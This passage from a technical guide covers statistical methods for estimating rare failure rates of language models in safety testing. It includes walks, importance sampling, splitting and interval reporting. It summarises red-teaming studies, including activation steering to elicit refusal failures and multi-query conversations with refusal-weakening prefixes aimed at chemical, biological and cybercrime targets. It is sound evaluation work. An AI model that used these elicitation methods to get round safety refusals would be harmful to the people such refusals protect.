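These figures assume that the model never fails outside the region. A prompt outside has weight 1.998, so one failure there would count as much as 999 failures inside. If a walk of 4,000 evaluations finds no failures outside the region, then by the earlier formula for runs without failures, they could still make up 3/(0.1 × 4,000) = 0.75% of the tilted distribution, or 1.5% of the target. Without an argument that rules out such failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1.5%, which is 150 times the estimate of 0.01%.

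A tilt can also neglect some of the failures it was meant to find. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts. For n independent draws, it is p²/n times

(1 − r)/r + D/r

where r is the share of failures among the tilted samples and D is a χ² divergence that measures how unevenly the tilt raises the probabilities of different failures. In the example r is 0.05 and D is 0, so the sum is 19.

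Suppose instead that half of all failures involve an unusual format, and the tilt favours the usual format so strongly that only one in 1,000 sampled failures has the unusual one. Then D is about 249, the sum is about 5,000, and a standard error of 30% takes 55,600 evaluations. An evaluator who plans for 211 evaluations will see about ten failures. In 99% of runs, all of them have the usual format and the estimate is near half the true rate. The observed failures in those runs have identical weights, so checking for uneven weights does not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method. They monitor the observed weights during training but cannot use them to certify that the method covers failures it has not sampled.

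### What a tilt does to the gap

Tilting keeps a walk in the region once it arrives, but may not help it get there. Suppose every proposal is a fresh draw from the target, and t(x) is K inside the region and 1 outside. The walk accepts every move into the region and accepts a move out with probability 1/K. If verdicts are fixed, these are the numbers for a standard error of 30%.

| K | Time in region | Independent evaluations | Spectral gap | Steps of the walk |
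|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 111,000 | 1 | 111,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 11,200 | 0.10 | 211,000 |
| 100 | 9% | 1,210 | 0.011 | 219,000 |
| 999 | 50% | 211 | 0.002 | 211,000 |

Each increase in K reduces the number of independent evaluations and the gap by about the same factor, so the walk gains nothing. Only one proposal in 1,000 lands in the region, just as with independent sampling, and the walk then mostly repeats that prompt.

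Smaller changes have the same difficulty. Suppose that without a tilt, the walk leaves the region with probability u per step. In the long run it enters as often as it leaves, so it enters from outside with probability u/999 per step. A tilt of K = 999 leaves the entry probability unchanged and lowers the exit probability to u/999. The gap is at most the sum of these two probabilities, about 0.002u, so λ is at least 0.998, which is above the value at which the advantage disappears.

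To get the saving, the evaluator has to help the walk find the failure region. The generator can propose changes that lead towards failures, or the score can rise gradually as prompts get closer to failing, so that the tilt favours those prompts too. Neither method proves that λ is as low as 0.9.

### An early test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such a guided walk against known answers. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions with independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal strings or English words. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest next-token score. For each model and distribution, they picked up to 256 tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method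 had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for plain sampling to see most of these events.

Their walk samples from a distribution proportional to π(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the model's score (logit) for the target token and T is a temperature. Lowering T tilts the distribution more strongly towards high scores. At each step, the walk picks a random position, uses the gradient of M to find replacement tokens likely to raise the score, proposes one, and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The gradient leads the walk towards the rare event, and M changes gradually, so this design has both features the previous example lacked.

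Wu and Hilton compared the steered walk with a simpler importance sampler that tilts each position separately and draws inputs independently. They also tested two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations or scores without searching for the event. The table gives the average loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
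|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian extrapolation of scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent tilted tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The walk was less accurate than the simpler sampler on the smallest model and clearly more accurate on the largest. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a position-by-position tilt can't represent. On the four-layer model, the walk's loss still ranged from 0.55 on one input distribution to 2.30 on another. Its typical error on that model, measured by squared error of the logarithm, was a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the best constant guess.

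An evaluator could not expect even this accuracy on a new problem, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. They did so partly because many estimates were exactly zero, where the loss is infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator is trying to find. When they ran the benchmark without the adjustment, both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The true values are also inexact, since 2³² inputs contain only about four occurrences of a token with probability 10⁻⁹.

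Wu and Hilton give no bound on the spectral gap and report no convergence test. They ran 32 walks of 3,072 steps for each token and discarded the first third of each walk as burn-in. For inputs of 33 tokens, a full walk has about 93 proposals per position. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the tested model, so thinning the walk would save no model calls.

They note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if its sampling probabilities can be computed. A growing pool, or an attacker that learns during the run, is unlikely to meet this condition. The search must also find failures, which can be infeasible even when their probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the output's probability can still be estimated by treating the hash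 as random.

### Chance in prompts and chance in responses

Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input, so only the choice of prompt was random. Several studies from 2026 instead fix one prompt x and estimate f(x), the probability that a randomly sampled response to x is a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one response per prompt can mislead. They gave five models 313 requests that the models should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely response, but it failed at least once on 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

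To avoid sampling 10,000 responses, they make failures more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They then sample from this altered model and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. The comparison is weakest at that level, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one failure on average. A larger vector produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven, so they search for a size that balances these effects.

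This method needs no spectral gap because a language model generates each response from scratch, so the draws are independent and λ is 0. The model also provides the exact probability of each response. The evaluator needs access to the model's internals.

Accurate values of f(x) for a few prompts don't give the failure rate p, which is an average over all prompts. Suppose every prompt in the worked example's region fails with probability 0.1. An evaluator who draws 500 prompts from the target and measures f(x) perfectly on each has a 61% chance of drawing none from the region and concluding that p is zero. An evaluator who tilts both prompts and responses multiplies the prompt's weight by the response's weight.

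The correlation also depends on whether chance enters through the choice of prompt or the sampling of responses. The tilted walk at λ = 0.9 needs 4,000 evaluations if a tenth of the region's prompts always fail. If instead every prompt in the region fails with probability 0.1 and the evaluator samples a new response at every step, only 1/19 of the variance lies between prompts. The correlation penalty applies only to that part, so about 411 evaluations are enough.

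Real prompts probably lie between these cases. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning, and found that rewording could change f(x) by several orders of magnitude, in one example from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. (An estimate as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² from 1,000 responses may also mean that the altered model missed the most likely way to fail.) Such jumps would reduce the correlation between neighbouring prompts in a walk and make it harder to find a score that rises gradually towards failure.

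### Walks through the space of responses

A walk can move through responses as well as prompts. Dorman and colleagues fixed the opening of a children's story and let a small model, TinyStories-8M, write the next 100 tokens. To estimate how often the result is very hard to read, they tilted the model's distribution by a readability score. The walk uses the cut-and-rewrite steps described earlier and accepts or rejects each new version based on the change in score.

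They used a series of tilts, each a little stronger than the one before, and started each stage where the last had ended. To find each tilt's unknown constant Z, they pooled the samples from all the tilts with some from the original model, treated the pool as a mixture, and solved for all the constants at once. This works only if some texts are likely under both of any two neighbouring tilts. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the walks reached densities several orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could measure.

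Dorman and colleagues saw strong tilts shrink the gap in practice. Walks with a strong tilt often got stuck on one highly repetitive text, because almost any rewrite lowered the score and was rejected. The team discarded all samples from a tilt when the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between walks with the variation within them, was 1.1 or more. Even so, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates in the far tail by almost as much as the estimates themselves. The team also warns against tilting directly by a pass/fail verdict, because a walk can't approach a failure gradually if the score has only two values.

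Yang and colleagues tested this type of walk on events with known probabilities. In each event, GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, produced a particular token somewhere in a ten-token continuation. The true probability is easy to measure by averaging the model's probability for the token at every position instead of waiting for the token to appear. The score that guided the walk also came from these probabilities.

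| True probability | Share of the walk's samples with the event | Walk's estimate | Estimate from a trained proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The walk did well on the most common event but never found the three rarest, although it generated 128,000 continuations for each. Yang and colleagues point out that such walks can pass the Gelman–Rubin test while missing the event entirely. The test compares walks with one another, and walks that have all missed the same region can give similar results.

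They attribute the zeros to local changes that can't reach isolated groups of texts. The tilt also seems to have been too weak, since the table shows that it made the two most common events only 1.7 and 5.8 times as frequent as under the original model. Yang and colleagues used one schedule of tilts for all events and 1,219 steps per walk at each tilt, whereas Dorman and colleagues had used 40,000. With a stronger tilt, the walk might have found more events, or it might have got stuck as Dorman and colleagues describe.

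The last column comes from Yang and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalizes it for differing too much from the original. They draw independent continuations from the copy and weight them. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on GPT-2 Small, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. It requires the model's weights and a differentiable score that is high for every kind of failure. If the score misses one kind, the copy may rarely produce it, which is the same problem as with the unusual format.

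### Multilevel splitting

Another approach reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu describe its standard form, adaptive multilevel splitting. For prompts, the method uses a score that measures how close each one is to failure, and it works as follows.

1. Draw N prompts from the target and score them.
2. Set a threshold that, for example, the best 10% reach, and discard the rest.
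3. Copy the survivors until there are N prompts again. Then move each copy with a walk that rejects any prompt below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold in the same way until it reaches actual failure, and multiply the shares that passed each level.

For p = 0.0001, four levels of 10% are enough. If the prompts at each level were independent, each share would have a relative variance of 9/N, so N = 400 prompts per level, or 1,600 evaluations in total, would give a relative standard error of about 30%. For p = 10⁻⁹, the same calculation gives nine levels of 900 prompts, or 8,100 evaluations, compared with about 11 billion for plain sampling.

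In reality the copies start out identical, and only the walk can make them different. If λ is 0.9 at every level, 20 steps reduce the correlation between a copy and its starting point to about 0.12. Each step needs a new score, so the total for four levels rises from 1,600 to about 24,400 evaluations. The evaluator also needs a bound on the gap at each level, and raising the threshold can shrink the gap by cutting the space into separate pieces.

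Suppose the prompts in the worked example's region all pass the first threshold and make up 1% of the prompts that do, and the walk can't enter the region without passing through scores below that threshold. With N = 400, 40 prompts survive the first level, and there is a 67% chance that none of them is from the region. If none is, the walk can't reach the region at any later level, and the final estimate is zero.

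Parulekar and Liu run the method on the vector of activations from which the model computes its next token, rather than on text, and use a gradient to help keep the walk among typical activations. The walk's stationary distribution is a fitted approximation to the true distribution of activations. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the method had a smaller average logarithmic error than the extrapolation from activations at all three model sizes, but its estimates were far too low on some inputs, especially hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the tails of the fitted distribution rather than to slow mixing, so a longer walk would not have corrected them.

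Splitting also needs a score with many levels. Parulekar and Liu could use the margin between the target token's score and the highest competing score, but there is no obvious equivalent for a judge who marks responses as pass or fail. *SCARCE* (2026) therefore learns its measure of closeness to failure from embeddings instead of asking an expert to design one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) takes its score from the model's internal representations, and its estimates vary a great deal with the settings. With the same layer's representation, changing a second setting moved the estimate from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.24 × 10⁻⁴. The reported uncertainty was sometimes twice the estimate.

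That method splits partly written responses by copying promising beginnings and letting the original model continue each copy with new random choices, so the copies diverge without a walk. They still share a beginning, though, so too much copying leaves few independent results. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that repeatedly copies the highest-scoring beginnings. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because most of the final texts descended from a few beginnings.

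## Reporting an interval without a spectral gap

Multilevel splitting requires a bound on the spectral gap at every level, and for walks through free text an evaluator can rarely prove even one. The evaluator can still report an interval, but must base it on something independent by design, such as separate walks, or on selection probabilities that the generator records as it runs.

### Each walk as one observation

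Suppose an evaluator runs 40 walks of 100 prompts each and draws each starting prompt independently. Results within a walk are correlated to an unknown degree, but different walks are independent. The evaluator therefore computes the share of failures in each walk and treats the 40 shares as independent measurements.

Suppose the 40 shares have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is 0.06/√40 = 0.0095, so the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.019. The formula for 4,000 independent evaluations would give a half-width of 0.008. The effective sample size is 0.08 × 0.92/0.0095², or about 820.

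At the earlier illustrative prices ($5 for a new prompt, $0.002 for a change and $0.05 for an evaluation), the 40 walks cost about $410, while 820 independent prompts would cost about $4,140. Walks with restarts offered no such saving under the Hoeffding bound because it assumes the worst case, whereas here the evaluator measures how much the walks differ.

This interval has no proven guarantee because it assumes that the average of 40 shares is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed interval from the same 40 shares, but its half-width is 0.21, and reaching ±0.02 would take 4,612 walks.

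The normal approximation is poor when a few walks contain most of the failures. The hidden region described earlier holds 1% of the target distribution and all the failures. If walks of 100 prompts neither enter nor leave it, there is a 67% chance that all 40 walks miss it. Each walk's share of failures is then zero, so the interval has zero width. In this case, the evaluator should count the walks that contain at least one failure. If none of the 40 does, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of walks with a failure is 7.2%. The failure rate per prompt can't exceed that share, so 7.2% is a valid upper limit for it too, however strong the correlation.

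The walks must be independent. Kaur counts a replication as independent only if it starts under a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier runs. This rules out walks that add to a common pool of prompts and walks by an attacker that retains information from earlier walks. A single walk can use any procedure, including a growing pool, a learning attacker or several descendants per prompt. The method therefore works for generators that no Markov-chain bound covers, as long as the evaluator counts each complete run as one observation.

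That can leave very few observations. Mitra's three archive runs had failure shares of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. Their mean is 25%, and the usual 95% interval for three measurements is ±96 percentage points.

### What short walks estimate

A walk's expected share of failures is the average of the failure probabilities at its positions. If the first prompt comes from the target distribution and every change preserves that distribution, each of those probabilities is p, so even a walk of five prompts that never leaves its topic gives an unbiased estimate of p. Slow movement only makes the walks differ more from one another, which widens the interval.

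If the walks start from a list of seeds, the estimate depends on their length. Suppose 30% of the seeds cause failures, the long-run failure rate is 5%, and each step multiplies the gap between the current rate and the long-run rate by λ, as in the sticky walk. Over 100 prompts, the average failure rate is 7.5% for λ = 0.9 and 20.8% for λ = 0.99. Running more walks narrows the interval around these averages but doesn't move them towards 5%. Discarding the first half of each walk lowers the 20.8% only to 16.9%, and an evaluator who doesn't know λ can't tell how much to discard.

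The evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting what the walks do estimate, such as "the average failure rate over the first 100 prompts of walks from this seed list". This rate is well defined without a spectral gap or even a stationary distribution.

### Clustered standard errors

When walks differ in length, the evaluator can get the error bars from the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for groups of related questions. With c as the group and s̄ as the overall average, it is essentially

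(1/n) √( Σ over groups of (Σ over results in c of (s − s̄))² )

If results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. For 40 walks of equal length, the formula gives a standard error close to the earlier 0.0095.

The correction varies widely between test sets. Miller found that it multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all responses to them. For one of its measurements, treating the rows as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

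Miller's formula assumes that the groups are independent draws, so each group has to be a whole walk. Grouping the prompts of one long walk by topic doesn't make the groups independent, because the walk moves from each topic to a related one. Treating the long walk as a single group doesn't work either, because the deviations from its own average add up to zero, which makes the standard error practically zero.

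The formula also needs a fair number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual error rate of 8% to 12%. By the 50-group rule, 40 walks are slightly too few.

### Counting whole conversations

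An evaluator can also define failure as an event of the whole walk. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) does this for conversations of five queries, using a framework called C3LLM.

The experiments used 68 scenarios, 28 on chemical and biological topics and 40 on cybercrime. Each scenario has a target that a model should never reveal and 100 related but less direct queries written by three language models. Two queries are linked in a graph if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is between 0.4 and 0.8, so linked queries are related but not near-copies. GPT-4o judges every response, and the conversation counts as a failure if any response reveals the target.

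The framework has three kinds of distribution over conversations:

- In the random-node distribution, the sampler draws each query from all those not yet used. In the main experiments it also adds, with probability 0.2, a prefix meant to weaken refusals.
- In the graph-path distribution, consecutive queries are linked. The sampler picks the last query first and works backwards. In one version the last query can be any of the 100, and in the other it must be similar to the target.
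- In the adaptive distribution, the sampler follows links and reacts to the model. After an answer, neighbours at least as similar to the target get 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, the less similar neighbours get the higher weight.

No query appears twice in a conversation, so the state of the Markov process includes the set of used queries. A path can run out of unused neighbours before the fifth query. Wang and colleagues define the distribution over complete conversations only. A sampler can draw from this distribution by discarding any incomplete path and starting again.

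For each scenario and distribution, they drew 50 conversations independently and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval contains every failure rate under which the observed count would not be extreme, and it is exact for any number of independent trials. With no failures in 50 conversations, it runs from 0 to 7.1%, and with 25 failures, from about 36% to 64%. The table gives the median lower and upper limits, in percent, over the 40 cybercrime scenarios.

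| Model | Random node with prefix | Path, any last query | Path, last query near target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
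| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |

On the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1% to 10.6% under all four sampling schemes. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 again had the highest limits, 55.4% to 82.1% with the random-node scheme. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

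The intervals don't require a spectral gap because the sample consists of 50 independent conversations, not 250 correlated queries. Correlation between queries within a conversation affects the conversation's probability of failure, which is the quantity being estimated. The Markov process only defines the distribution of conversations. The intervals would be equally valid with any other program that starts each conversation from scratch, even one that reacts to the model's responses.

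The result is a rate per conversation, which can't be converted into a rate per response. If 30% of five-query conversations contain a failure, the failure rate per response could be anything from 6% to 30%. The rate also depends on the length of the conversation. In a test on one scenario, longer conversations raised the limits for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude but barely changed them for gpt-oss and Mistral. Under the adaptive scheme, models receive different queries, so a difference between two models' rates partly reflects the queries. The random-node and graph-path schemes don't have this problem.

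Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true failure rate. With 68 scenarios and four schemes, each model has 272 intervals, and up to 14 of them could be expected to miss. Fifty conversations also give wide intervals. Guaranteeing a margin of ±0.02 for one scenario and one scheme takes 4,612 conversations, or about 23,000 queries.

Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with failure shares on fixed prompts. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the share for single queries in 157 of 160 cases, but that far above the share for the original, fixed five-query sequences in only 22. So most of the additional failures come from asking several queries in a row rather than from sampling new sequences.

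In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) count prompts instead of conversations. To decide whether a prompt is risky, they explore the model's possible responses in order of probability until they can prove that the chance of a violation is above or below a chosen threshold. Doing this for independently drawn prompts gives a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in a distribution. On three tasks and five models, they certified with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky. The method requires the model's token probabilities but, again, no spectral gap.

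### Error bars from one long walk

If there is only one long walk, an evaluator can cut it into consecutive batches and treat the batch averages as if they came from separate walks. With a batches of b prompts and batch averages Ȳⱼ, the estimated long-run variance is

σ̂² = b/(a − 1) × Σ (Ȳⱼ − p̂)²

and the standard error is σ̂/√n, where n = ab. Another approach estimates the autocorrelations up to some cutoff lag and adds them up. *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2008) covers both. In each case the interval is valid only asymptotically, meaning that its coverage approaches 95% as the walk grows.

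Neighbouring batches are not independent, because the end of one is next to the start of the other. Short batches therefore make the estimated variance too small. Long batches avoid this, but leave so few averages that the estimate is noisy. *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (2018) analyses this trade-off. The next table applies the formula to a sticky walk of 10,000 prompts with λ = 0.9, for which the true variance is 19 times what it would be without correlation.

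| Batch length | Number of batches | Average estimate of the factor | Interval width compared with the correct one | Noise in the variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 62% | ±4% |
| 100 | 100 | 17.2 | 95% | ±14% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 99% | ±47% |

Adding autocorrelations has the same weakness. With a cutoff at lag 10, the sum gives a factor of 12.7 instead of 19.

The right batch length depends on λ, which the evaluator doesn't know. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo* recommends letting both the length and the number of batches grow with the run, because the variance estimate doesn't converge if the number of batches is fixed. *Fixed-width output analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* generally recommends a length of √n, which is 100 here. That length works well at λ = 0.9, but at λ = 0.99 the interval is only 61% as wide as it should be, so a nominal 95% interval covers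 the true rate about 76% of the time.

In that paper's simulations, every estimated coverage was below 95%. It was particularly low in an example of estimating a small probability, which is the usual goal of a safety test. The version with a fixed number of batches underestimated the standard error, so a rule that stops the run at a given precision would stop too early.

None of these methods detects when the walk has missed a region. In the earlier example of a hidden region where the model always fails, nine in ten walks of 100,000 steps contain no failures. Every batch average in those walks is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero for any batch length. If the evaluator can draw several starting prompts from the target distribution, it is better to split the same number of evaluations among separate walks, since each start has its own chance of landing in the region.

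### Generators that record their choices

Some generators choose each prompt at random with probabilities they can compute, and update those probabilities as results come in. For these there are error bars that need neither a Markov chain nor a gap. Let q_t(x) be the probability of choosing prompt x at step t, given everything that has happened so far, and let y_t be the verdict, 1 for a failure. The evaluator records

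Z_t = y_t × π(x_t)/q_t(x_t)

and averages these values. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, uses this formula for groups of prompts with known target shares. It resembles the weight in importance sampling, except that the sampling distribution can change at every step.

The expected value of Z_t, given the whole past, is the sum of q_t(x) × π(x)/q_t(x) × f(x) over all prompts. The q_t(x) cancels, leaving the sum of π(x) × f(x), which is p. So the error Z_t − p has mean zero at every step, whatever the generator has learned. The running total of such errors is called a martingale. Errors at different steps are uncorrelated because the later one has mean zero whatever the earlier one was, so the variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the individual errors.

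The earlier model fails on 10% of long prompts and 0.1% of short ones, and 5% of the target is long. If the generator picks a long prompt with probability 0.5, a failure counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 on a long prompt and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 on a short one. The weighted failures average 0.595%, the correct rate. If the generator later raises the probability to 0.8, the weights become 0.0625 and 4.75, and the average is still 0.595%.

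Changing how often long prompts are chosen affects only the variance. Compared with sampling from the target, choosing them half the time reduces the variance by a factor of 2.6, but choosing them 80% of the time reduces it by a factor of only 1.2. By Hait's formula, the variance is smallest when long prompts are chosen 34% of the time.

q_t(x) must be known, and it must be positive for every prompt with positive target probability. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues point out in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) that the second requirement excludes rules that always take the option with the best score so far. It also excludes ordinary prompt walks, which can reach only slight variations of the current prompt in one step.

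Mixing in fresh draws satisfies the condition but removes the advantage of walking. Suppose the generator draws from the target with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise changes the current prompt. A typical variation might have probability 10⁻²⁰ under the target and 0.01 under the generator, so its weight is about 10⁻¹⁸. A fresh draw far from the current prompt has a weight of 10, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the fresh draws. The method suits generators that choose from a fixed list of prompts.

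### Intervals from martingales

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to martingales. If no weight exceeds w, an interval based on it needs w² times as many evaluations as independent sampling from the target. An interval of ±0.02 at 95% confidence needs about 16,600 evaluations if the largest weight is 1.9 and 104,000 if it is 4.75. The selection rule in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) allows weights of up to 20. With 1,200 evaluations, the inequality then gives a half-width of 1.57 for a rate that lies between 0 and 1.

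Wu and colleagues therefore use a central limit theorem for martingales to get an approximate interval. Their method first predicts the model's result on every question from the results of about 2,200 earlier models. It then samples questions with uncertain results more often and corrects the prediction with weighted results. On two large collections of test questions with complete historical data, the method was as accurate as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions, and the intervals covered the true score close to 95% of the time. On a new test without such data, it was only as accurate as uniform sampling with at most 1.32 times as many questions. Wu and colleagues expect no gain without data to base predictions on, which may be the case when an evaluator tests for a new kind of failure.

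Other methods give proven intervals that remain valid even if the evaluator checks them after every result and stops when they are narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee when used this way. The intervals are built from imaginary bets, one against each candidate failure rate. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on whether the next weighted result will be above or below the candidate rate, at odds that are fair if that rate is correct. Against the correct rate, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval consists of all rates against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 units.

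Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct intervals of this kind whose width depends on the observed variance instead of the largest possible weight. This matters if most weights are about 5 but a small group of cases could have weights of 1,000. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) shows that very small selection probabilities still force the bettor to make smaller bets, so the interval shrinks more slowly. In the paper's simulations, choosing questions uniformly was often as good as using the adaptive rules.

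*CELEUS* (2026) combines betting with a minimum selection probability and predictions from a smaller model. On three benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled examples than betting with uniform sampling to reach an interval 0.05 wide. Its way of computing the interval alone, with uniform sampling and no predictions, saved 37% to 46%. The method first runs the tested model on the whole pool, up to 127,600 examples, so it saves judgements but not queries. Cer-Eval, an earlier adaptive method, used the same data to group the examples and to compute the interval. In a synthetic test designed to expose this problem, its interval missed the true value in 16% of runs instead of the stated 5%.

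Adaptive allocation helps least when prompts hardly differ. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), it reduced the number of responses needed by 43% or more on several benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, a safety test where the model refused nearly every prompt, adaptive allocation had little advantage over equal allocation.

### What a clean result proves

Kaur measures the value of a run without failures by how much it should shift the odds between two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀. After n clean trials the odds shift towards the acceptable rate by the factor

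((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))ⁿ

For 520 clean prompts, the factor is 13.7 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%, so the run provides little evidence about failures that rare.

The formula assumes that trials are approximately independent. If the 520 prompts came from walks like the 40 in the first example, where 4,000 evaluations were equivalent to about 820 independent ones, they would be equivalent to about 106, and the factor of 13.7 would fall to roughly 1.7. Kaur describes replacing the actual sample size with the effective one as a first-order heuristic. An effective sample size is also not a valid input for a Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that lets the failure probability vary between groups, such as the beta-binomial.

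In an adaptive search, each complete campaign is one trial. The evidence from a clean campaign, one that finds no failure, depends on how likely a campaign is to find a failure in a model with the problem and in an acceptable model. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, one clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, the factor is only 1.5, although the campaign is just as good at finding failures in a bad model. The evaluator has to measure the first probability on a reference model known to have the problem. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

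### What the evaluator should state

Published results often leave out the information needed to compute an interval. Kaur looked at nine safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a failure rate, and none with information about dependence. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, and nobody can compute the rate per response without the number of failing responses.

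An evaluator who reports a failure rate from a walk should state:

- the target distribution, and the proof or evidence that the walk samples from it;
- how each walk started (a draw from the target, a random seed or a hand-picked one) and how many prompts the evaluator discarded at the beginning;
- the number of walks, their length, anything they shared, and whether the reported rate is per response, prompt or conversation;
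- how many descendants a prompt could have, and whether this depended on the results;
- where any value of λ comes from (a proof, an assumption or an estimate from the run) or, if there is none, which other method produced the interval;
- the exact number of failures and evaluations, with the effective sample size and how the evaluator calculated it.

For the 40 walks, a sufficient statement could be: "We drew 40 prompts independently from the target distribution and started a walk of 100 prompts from each, using changes that preserve that distribution. No prompt had more than one successor, and the walks ran independently of each other. The model failed on 320 of 4,000 responses, or 8.0%. We calculated an approximate 95% interval of 6.1% to 9.9% from the variation between walks, without using a value of λ. The effective sample size is about 820."
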